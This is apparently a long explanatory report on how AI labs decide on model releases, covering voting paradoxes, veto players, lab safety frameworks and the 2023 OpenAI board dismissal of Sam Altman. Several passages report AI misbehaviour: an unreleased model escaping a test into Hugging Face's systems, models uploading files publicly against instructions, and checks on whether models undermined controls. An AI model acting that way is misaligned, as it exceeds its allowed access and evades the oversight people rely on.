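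Voting on the conclusion is the more cautious method when a release has to meet several requirements. A majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts every premise, so any model that passes a vote on the conclusion would pass a vote on the premises, but a model can pass on the premises and fail on the conclusion. Suppose each of three members judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the model meets both requirements, the committee approves it about 80% of the time by voting on the premises and 70% by voting on the conclusion. If its safeguards do not work but its tests were adequate, the committee wrongly approves it about 9% of the time by voting on the premises and 7% by voting on the conclusion. Which method is better depends on how much worse a bad release is than a needless delay. When the two methods would give different results, a chair who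 already knows the members' views can decide the outcome by choosing the method.

List and Pettit proved that this problem, too, goes beyond majority voting. They assume that every member has a complete and consistent set of judgments and accepts whatever follows from them. A procedure for combining these judgments must give the group a set with the same qualities, whatever judgments of this kind the members hold. It must also give every member equal weight and reach the same verdict on any two propositions with the same supporters. No procedure can meet all these conditions when the group has to judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

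The table proves this for a committee of three. "The tests were adequate", "the safeguards work" and "do not release" each have exactly two supporters. If the group treats its members equally and the propositions equally, it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent with the lab's rule. Rejecting all three means the group thinks the tests were inadequate and the safeguards do not work, but that it should release the model anyway.

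### Veto players

Many organisations require certain people to agree instead of voting. This would stop the cycle between Hold, Staged and Full. If every faction had a veto, at least one would object to any change, and the committee would stay with whichever option was already in place. Vetoes also appear when theorists relax Arrow's conditions. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied procedures in which the group's strict preferences are consistent but its ties are not necessarily so. The group could be indifferent between Hold and Staged, and between Staged and Full, but still prefer Hold to Full. He found that if Arrow's other conditions are kept, every such procedure has a set of people, possibly a single dictator, who get their way when they all agree and who each have a veto.

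The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of veto players. In Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the main question is how easily different governments can change what they are doing. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. If W₁ is the set of changes that the first player prefers, W₂ the set that the second prefers, and so on, then the set of changes that can pass is

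W = W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ

The sign ∩ means a change has to belong to all the sets. Adding a veto player can remove changes from W but never add any.

Suppose the law requires 2 weeks of outside testing before a release, and each official prefers whatever period is closest to their own ideal. An official who wants 8 weeks will accept anything between 2 and 14. An official who wants 5 will accept anything between 2 and 8. If both have a veto, they can agree on any period between 2 and 8 weeks. Adding a third official with a veto who wants 6 weeks doesn't change this range, because that official would accept anything between 2 and 10. If the third official wants 3 weeks instead, the range shrinks to between 2 and 4. If the third official wants only 1 week, the three cannot agree on any change.

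An extra player whose ideal lies between those of the existing ones therefore makes no difference. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". The number of bodies that must sign a document is thus a poor guide to how hard it is to change, because three offices that want nearly the same thing may act as one. The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. With the original two officials, the one who wants five weeks can propose five and get it. If the other official makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead, that official can get almost eight.

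The evidence for the theory is mixed. Tsebelis cites the European Union, whose governments stopped insisting on unanimity in 1987 and completed the single market within five years. But they changed the voting rule partly because they wanted the single market, so the new rule doesn't fully explain the result. His study of European labour laws found fewer significant laws where there were more veto players. But David Mayhew found in 1991 that the United States passed about as many important laws when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Tsebelis replies that even a united government needs support from both parties, because ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes and the minority party can therefore nearly always block a bill. His reply is plausible, but it shows how much the theory depends on identifying the real veto players. An analyst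 who identifies them after seeing the result can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

Tsebelis does not claim that stability is good in itself. Requiring one more party's consent to weaken a testing rule protects the rule, but requiring it to introduce one makes adoption less likely. If veto players stay deadlocked long enough, officials and judges may start making policy themselves.

### What it costs to restore consistency

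Groups do make consistent decisions, often because their members talk before they vote. Even if they still prefer different answers, it can be enough for them to agree on what the disagreement is about, as the factions did once they all thought only about the number of users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues which found that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to a single scale.

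Something similar holds for judgments. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the dilemma disappears if the members can line up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. If Member 3 came to doubt the safeguards as well as the tests, the three would line up from most to least trusting. The majority would then accept the tests, reject the safeguards and oppose release, as Member 2 does.

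Discussion takes time, and a lab with a launch date may not have much. It can also make a group consistent for bad reasons. If C drops its worry about leaks because the others are tired of hearing it, the cycle disappears, but the group may be ignoring a real risk.

A committee can also require larger majorities. For three linked propositions, such as those about tests, safeguards and release, List and Pettit's formula requires more than two-thirds support before the group accepts any of them, which guarantees that the group will not contradict itself. But in a committee of three, this means unanimity. The members in the table do not all agree on anything, so they would decide nothing and the default would take effect. Voting on only two options is quicker. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting between two options is the only procedure that meets a short list of attractive conditions,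 as List and Pettit note in a later comparison of their theorem with Arrow's. But somebody has to choose the two options, and that person has the same power as the chair in the first example.

The surest remedy is to let one person decide. *Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Kravitz, 2009) states this solution to Arrow's problem as "Appoint someone with transitive preferences as king," meaning someone whose preferences contain no cycles. OpenAI's framework does roughly this by leaving the final choice to the chief executive. The core of Krasner's objection to the bargaining model is likewise that a president who cares about an issue can settle it himself. List and Pettit describe a milder version, in which the leader steps in only when the group's judgments conflict, and members can appeal.

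An organisation with a single decider is consistent at any one time, but less so over the years. Tsebelis points out that its policy changes whenever that person changes their mind or is replaced. The decider may also consult nobody who disagrees, and so miss what other members know.

Hierarchy saves the leader time because subordinates examine the details and present a few options. But even a leader who ranks those options consistently cannot choose one the staff have already discarded. The leader also has to rely on what the staff report. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, in which one person (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. The agent may hide information, such as a worrying test result, or a lack of effort, such as failing to run a test properly.

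Suppose an executive will release a model only if she thinks the chance of a serious incident is below 5%. Her launch team gets a bonus for releases and would accept any risk below 15%. Only the team knows the true figure, and as far as the executive can tell, it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. If she believes whatever the team reports, it will claim a figure below 5% whenever the true one is below 15%, and the models she releases will carry an average risk of 7.5%. If she works this out, she will stop relying on the team's reports and hold back even a model with a 1% risk. Both sides would do better if the team could commit to telling the truth.

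An agent can mislead without lying. The Air Force officers who told Kennedy that an air strike had to be massive seem to have believed it. Even if Kennedy made the decision alone, he could still be relying on their manual. An executive can reduce the problem by paying for independent tests, rewarding staff for accurate forecasts instead of launches, or getting separate reports from two teams with opposite interests. All of these take money or time, and an outside tester who hopes for another contract is also an agent with something to gain.

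## Who decides inside a lab whether a model is released?

At some large AI labs, one or two people make the final decision to release a model, while at others a committee or leadership team makes it. The labs also differ in whose advice the decision-makers must hear first, how many other people see that advice, and how easily the decision-makers can change the rules.

### OpenAI's route from tests to launch

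OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, with warning scores set in advance. If the model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it has not reached a capability threshold and request no further tests. Otherwise, the group can request slower tests, such as laboratory trials or attacks on the model by outside experts. The group makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence and is not bound by the warning scores. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one person can determine the group's advice.

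When the group then assesses the safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The chief executive or a delegate can reject its recommendation, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and the board can reverse it.

This chain of command dates from a draft that OpenAI published in December 2023, but the tests and limits have changed a lot since. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its lower risk levels, saying they had played no practical part in the work. It also stopped judging safeguards by repeating the dangerous-capability tests with them switched on, a method it now called flawed, and began to assess each safeguard separately. This was probably an improvement, because a model can refuse every question in a test and still help a user who words the request differently. Fortune (2025) found safety experts split over the new version.

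The 2025 version also removed persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI tests for. A year later, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. It covers "harmful manipulation", though OpenAI describes its methods for assessing this as exploratory. Because of those rules, it also covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the older framework, which OpenAI still uses, starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

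It is less clear who now researches the risks and runs the tests. The 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework assigned this work to a Preparedness team, which was also to forecast risks and report to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version refers only to "our team". The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The 2025 wording would have allowed OpenAI to reorganise the team without changing the framework.

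OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, partly because of Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives another reason, a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI then described its new procedures in a series of posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposed that staff should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. The documents would ideally be safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its own.

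OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November a model needed one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. The review before employee use is an added checkpoint. But OpenAI wrote that its decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every release the framework covers. The difference could be imprecise wording, or the group's role may have shrunk.

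With Astra, OpenAI also had to apply a rule it had never needed before. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level, and in 2025 it had not specified any. OpenAI set out the safeguards for Astra two days before the release, in the same post that announced the model was Critical. It had been tightening its controls since early August, so the timing doesn't prove that it fitted the standard to the model, but it was writing the standard while waiting to launch the product that had to meet it.

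### Anthropic's two approvers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer is a staff member who carries out the policy and interprets it in doubtful cases. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. If both must approve, the officer can block development or release, though it would take courage to do so against the chief executive's wishes.

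They base their decision on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, what protections are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the officer then approve the report and send it, with the criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. A new model does not need its own Risk Report, but if it is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the model's risks when it goes on sale.

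In most cases the board and the Trust therefore learn of a decision after the executives have made it. However, they must approve the report themselves if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. A marginal-risk argument is that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Executives under commercial pressure could easily persuade themselves of this, so it is sensible to require further approval. But whether the argument played a "major role" is a question of interpretation, and those questions go to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

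Outside review is compulsory only if two conditions hold. First, a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, meaning either that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. Second, the public version of the Risk Report leaves out so much that a reader could not properly assess its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that the second condition is met.

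Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so a model could already be on sale when they finish. Anthropic hopes to have the outside review take place before the board's and may later require this.

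Anthropic's chief executive has less control over its Responsible Scaling Policy than OpenAI's has over its Preparedness Framework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic still issued five versions between February and July 2026. In the last one, it promised fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

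### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of its safety policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most dangerous capabilities, the industry-wide measures are much more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt them alone.

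Anthropic describes this as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from a limit that nobody wants to accept alone. If one careful lab stopped while the rest went on, the least careful labs would set the pace of AI development, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

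Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations under the new policy. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In April it added that it might also pause in other circumstances.

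Critics objected that the new policy removed a clear line. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told TIME when the policy came out that without such lines the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the promises to delay, because Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is. The promise that depends on a lead does not apply when several labs are close together, which is when the pressure to cut corners on safety is greatest. No lab will stop first if every lab believes that stopping alone is useless.

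Anthropic's board was able to withdraw the old promise before it became burdensome, so the promise was weaker than it looked. Anthropic could say this in its defense, but it is also a reason to doubt the new promises. The rewrite did bring more disclosure, because Anthropic must now admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outsiders now know more about what the company believes but have less to hold it to. Labs still sometimes stop voluntarily, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

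### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, staff write a safety case when a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council.

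Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team reads the evidence and can approve a release, ask for more tests or demand stronger safeguards. Meta keeps a model inside the company if it rates the risk as high, and stops development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot reduce it.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, gives the decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. The staff who recommend a release must argue in writing that safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh it.

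xAI's framework of August 2025 has unusually definite numbers and says little about who makes the decision. The company aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, for example, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. It planned to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | What the lab publishes |
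|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025, with later posts) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board, by reversing the decision | Test results and reasons for major releases |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts, with criticism from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Probably either of them; board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Risk Reports every 3–6 months; system cards |
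| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body | Model cards |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, other reviewers | A leadership team | The same team | Model cards and research papers |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives for AI governance or delegates | The same executives | Documents on a model's abilities and limits |
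| xAI (2025) | Risk owners for each danger | Unclear | Unclear | Model cards |

### What happened in practice

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such releases, but it had not approved this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version and said the safety board had approved them afterwards. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a member of OpenAI's board of directors learned of the breach from an employee in a corridor.

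Microsoft's confirmation makes this one of the best-documented breaches of a release procedure. The joint board formally had more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has now, because a release needed its approval. That requirement did not stop the test, because the people running it did not ask for approval.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests under its new framework into about a week to meet a May launch date. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team said that the week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was looking for a better way to do them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

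OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before the launch. This and the newspaper's account can both be true, because outsiders could have had months with unfinished versions while the staff had a week for the tests that fed into the formal decision. A short final round is risky because the finished model may behave differently from earlier versions, and because a bad result would arrive when cancelling the launch would be most embarrassing.

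The pressure on testing time continued after GPT-4o. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to do work that had taken months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. In its framework of the same month, it also favoured automated tests, giving its more frequent model releases as the reason. Automation can speed up existing tests, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of.

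Several labs have published safety reports late or not at all:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It explained that the first release had been experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, because it did not regard the model as a frontier model.
- xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card the following month. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before the launch.

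Google's and OpenAI's replies both depend on how the company classified its model. A lab that promises a report with every frontier model can avoid writing one by deciding that a model isn't frontier, or by calling its release an experiment. It may have been fair for OpenAI to exclude GPT-4.1, which was less capable than some models the company already had, but outsiders had to take the classification on trust.

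Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. After the change, made on 14 May 2025, the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it months before the release.

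Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Under the July version, a model would not cross the threshold if AI was greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic said it was trying to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had proved difficult to define. Crossing the threshold can trigger outside review and the promises to delay.

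### Internal use

Labs often let their own staff use a model after fewer checks than they require for a public release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model that reaches the High level for biology needs safeguards against misuse only before it goes to outside users, although security controls against theft apply earlier. The company's legal-compliance framework covers released models, but covers those used internally only "in some cases". If Anthropic judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the company has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model during that time.

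There are practical reasons for the difference. Researchers have to run a model to test it, and often have to use it to find out what it does. Employees are few and vetted by the company, whereas anyone can sign up for a public product. Internal use also tends to spread gradually from one research team to many, so there may be no point at which an executive has to approve it. Customers and journalists notice a launch, but they cannot see what a lab runs internally.

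These reasons made more sense when the main worry was what a criminal might ask a model to do. A model that acts on its own can cause harm even when only employees are using it. The escape into Hugging Face's systems happened during testing, and the monitoring that might have caught it was not running on that model. The decision whether to monitor it had depended on a forecast of its abilities, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated them.

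In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one, from October 2025, a model could not find a source it needed for a test, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting site and tried to cite it. In another, from April 2026, an AI agent put files on the internet to share them with other agents in its group, although the group had been told to use only local files. Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents months late. OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that the industry had no common standard for such disclosures, and it proposed one. Under its new procedure, researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further.

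OpenAI has since tightened its rules for internal work. It now monitors all internal use of frontier models that have access to tools, and trains such models without a live internet connection. In August the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost, and OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Google DeepMind had reached a similar view in 2025, when it extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

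Outsiders are also starting to examine internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use and whether the company could detect such attempts.

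OpenAI's assessors will be able to report problems, but the company will decide what to do about them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had fallen short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the scheme as part of its commitments under a White House accord. California is also suing OpenAI, and its attorney general says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test these allegations.

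### Does an adviser need a veto?

Executives can ignore the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, so a sceptic could call the group ornamental. OpenAI has kept adding advisers of this kind. In December 2025 it announced the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025).

The usual argument for a single decider is that one person acts faster and everyone knows whom to blame. Speed matters in an emergency. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra within about a day of concluding that the model might be Critical. A group with a veto over releases would not have slowed this down, because it could only have stopped a launch. Such a veto would delay some safe models, which would hurt the company and defenders who need the model, but the delay would rarely be an emergency.

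The argument about blame is stronger, as long as people can find out what advice the decider received. An executive who overrules the experts takes a personal risk if the disagreement becomes known. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but its framework does not require it to publish the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive material. Anthropic sends the internal criticism of a Risk Report to its board and Trust along with the decision, so the people who oversee the chief executive can see what he was told. Confidentiality limits how much of this the public can read at either company.

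Advice can therefore have some force without a veto, and the Bing test in India shows that a veto can fail if people bypass it. The advisers' independence probably matters more than their formal power. If OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group a veto, the company's leadership would still choose the members and could replace them when their one-year terms ended. A group with longer terms, appointed by the board and free to publish its disagreements, might restrain a chief executive more even if it could only advise.

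## Who can overrule a lab's chief executive?

A company's board of directors can normally dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Outsiders know more about this attempt to overrule the head of an AI lab than about any other, because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later sued Altman and the company, and many of the people involved testified under oath. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in the spring of 2026.

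### What the directors knew

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, by majority vote. The board owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission of AI that benefits humanity, not to investors such as Microsoft. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

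Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025. He waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He then told the independent directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

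The independent directors also had complaints about Altman. They were meant to supervise him, but much of what they knew about the company came from him. Toner testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that he had not told them about the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. They were also surprised to find that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million, though he said he did not profit from it. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

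The evidence against Altman was mostly second-hand. Nearly all the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever repeated her claim that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, and Sutskever did not check it with that executive. He also accused Altman in the memo of lying about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed approval from the joint safety board with Microsoft. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. In the memo, he suggested people the directors might interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them.

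The directors may have felt they had little time. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman and Sutskever discussed asking her to leave the board, and Sutskever supported the idea at least once. The writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Altman would have had that majority if Sutskever had sided with him and Brockman, since the three would have outvoted the two remaining independent directors. Sutskever himself blamed the rush on the board's inexperience.

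### From the vote to the settlement

On Thursday, 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They had not asked Altman or Brockman for their side or consulted Microsoft, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial.

The directors told Altman on Friday that they were removing him, and published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman testified that he warned them this was a terrible way to do it, and that they replied it was too late to stop. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had known nothing about the plan.

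By Saturday Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that a planned share sale was in doubt. The sale would have let employees cash out some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled being very unhappy about the idea and said the other directors were more open to it. Toner testified that it was worth considering, given how difficult their options were. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

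OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that allowing this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who described the exchange in his deposition, said his own answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". At one meeting, the executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither.

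On Sunday the board publicly repeated that it stood by its decision, and it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes in detail the 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things were going well or badly. Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad," and told him the directors did not care if everyone quit. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

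On Monday, 20 November, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter saying they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft. More than 750 people, nearly the whole company, signed it within days. Murati's name came first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, also signed.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive, initially without a board seat, and Brockman came back too. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

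Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track the same night. It went ahead in 2024.

According to Piedmont Exedra, Altman testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by one that was stable and "would work with me". Nadella admitted in court that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. He said he had mostly proposed business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors, but they were choosing from names that Altman and Microsoft would accept.

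### The directors' account and Altman's

Toner and McCauley said Altman, the chief executive, misled the board and resisted its supervision. Altman told the jury there had been misunderstandings and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Murati's testimony supports parts of both accounts. The Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her saying that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive. But she also called her concerns "completely management related". In September 2022 she had already complained to Altman in writing about constant panic and changing priorities.

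After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's summary of the investigation, published in March 2024, attributes the firing to a loss of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also says that the old board acted too quickly and without a full inquiry. According to the summary, the old board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

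This last finding does not show that the dismissal was unjustified, because a board may have good reasons to dismiss someone it is not obliged to dismiss. The committee's members also had a stake in the outcome, since they had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back. Their most credible findings are therefore the ones that favour the old directors, including the finding that the old directors' public statement gave their reasons accurately.

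The finding about safety is harder to interpret. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing AI safely. Some of the alleged lies concerned safety reviews. But nobody has produced evidence that the directors thought a particular product was dangerous. They seem to have worried that Altman might not tell them if one were. Toner and McCauley said in response to the review that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

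### Why the vote did not hold

The board could fire Altman, but it could not make anyone work for his successor. Almost everything of value at OpenAI depended on its researchers and on Microsoft's money and computers. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" because it made the staff's threat to leave much more credible (Luciano-Adams 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Employees who might have hesitated to give up a salary could now expect to do similar work with the same colleagues. Nadella acknowledged that he had offered to spend up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

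The expected-utility formula shows why Microsoft's offer mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a director values keeping both the company and its new chief executive at 100, the collapse of the company at −200, and Altman's return under a new board at 20. If p is the probability that the staff leave, the expected value of holding firm is 100(1 − p) − 200p, or 100 − 300p, which is more than 20 only if p is below about 27%. A director who valued the collapse at 0, as neither good nor bad for the mission, would hold firm up to a probability of 80%. The offer raised p for every director. Toner's remark about the mission and Sutskever's reaction to it suggest that the directors also disagreed about how bad a collapse would be.

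The directors made their position worse by giving few reasons. Nadella said he could not get a clear answer from them, and called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The directors also relied on Murati without securing her public support. According to Toner's testimony, Murati did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she never told her staff that her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize how much her own position would influence the outcome.

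The share sale's influence on the staff is less certain. It gave many of them a financial reason to want the company intact, and the sale's prospects recovered as soon as Altman returned. But many employees also admired Altman, and in their letter they complained about the board's conduct and the damage to their work. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own shares.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

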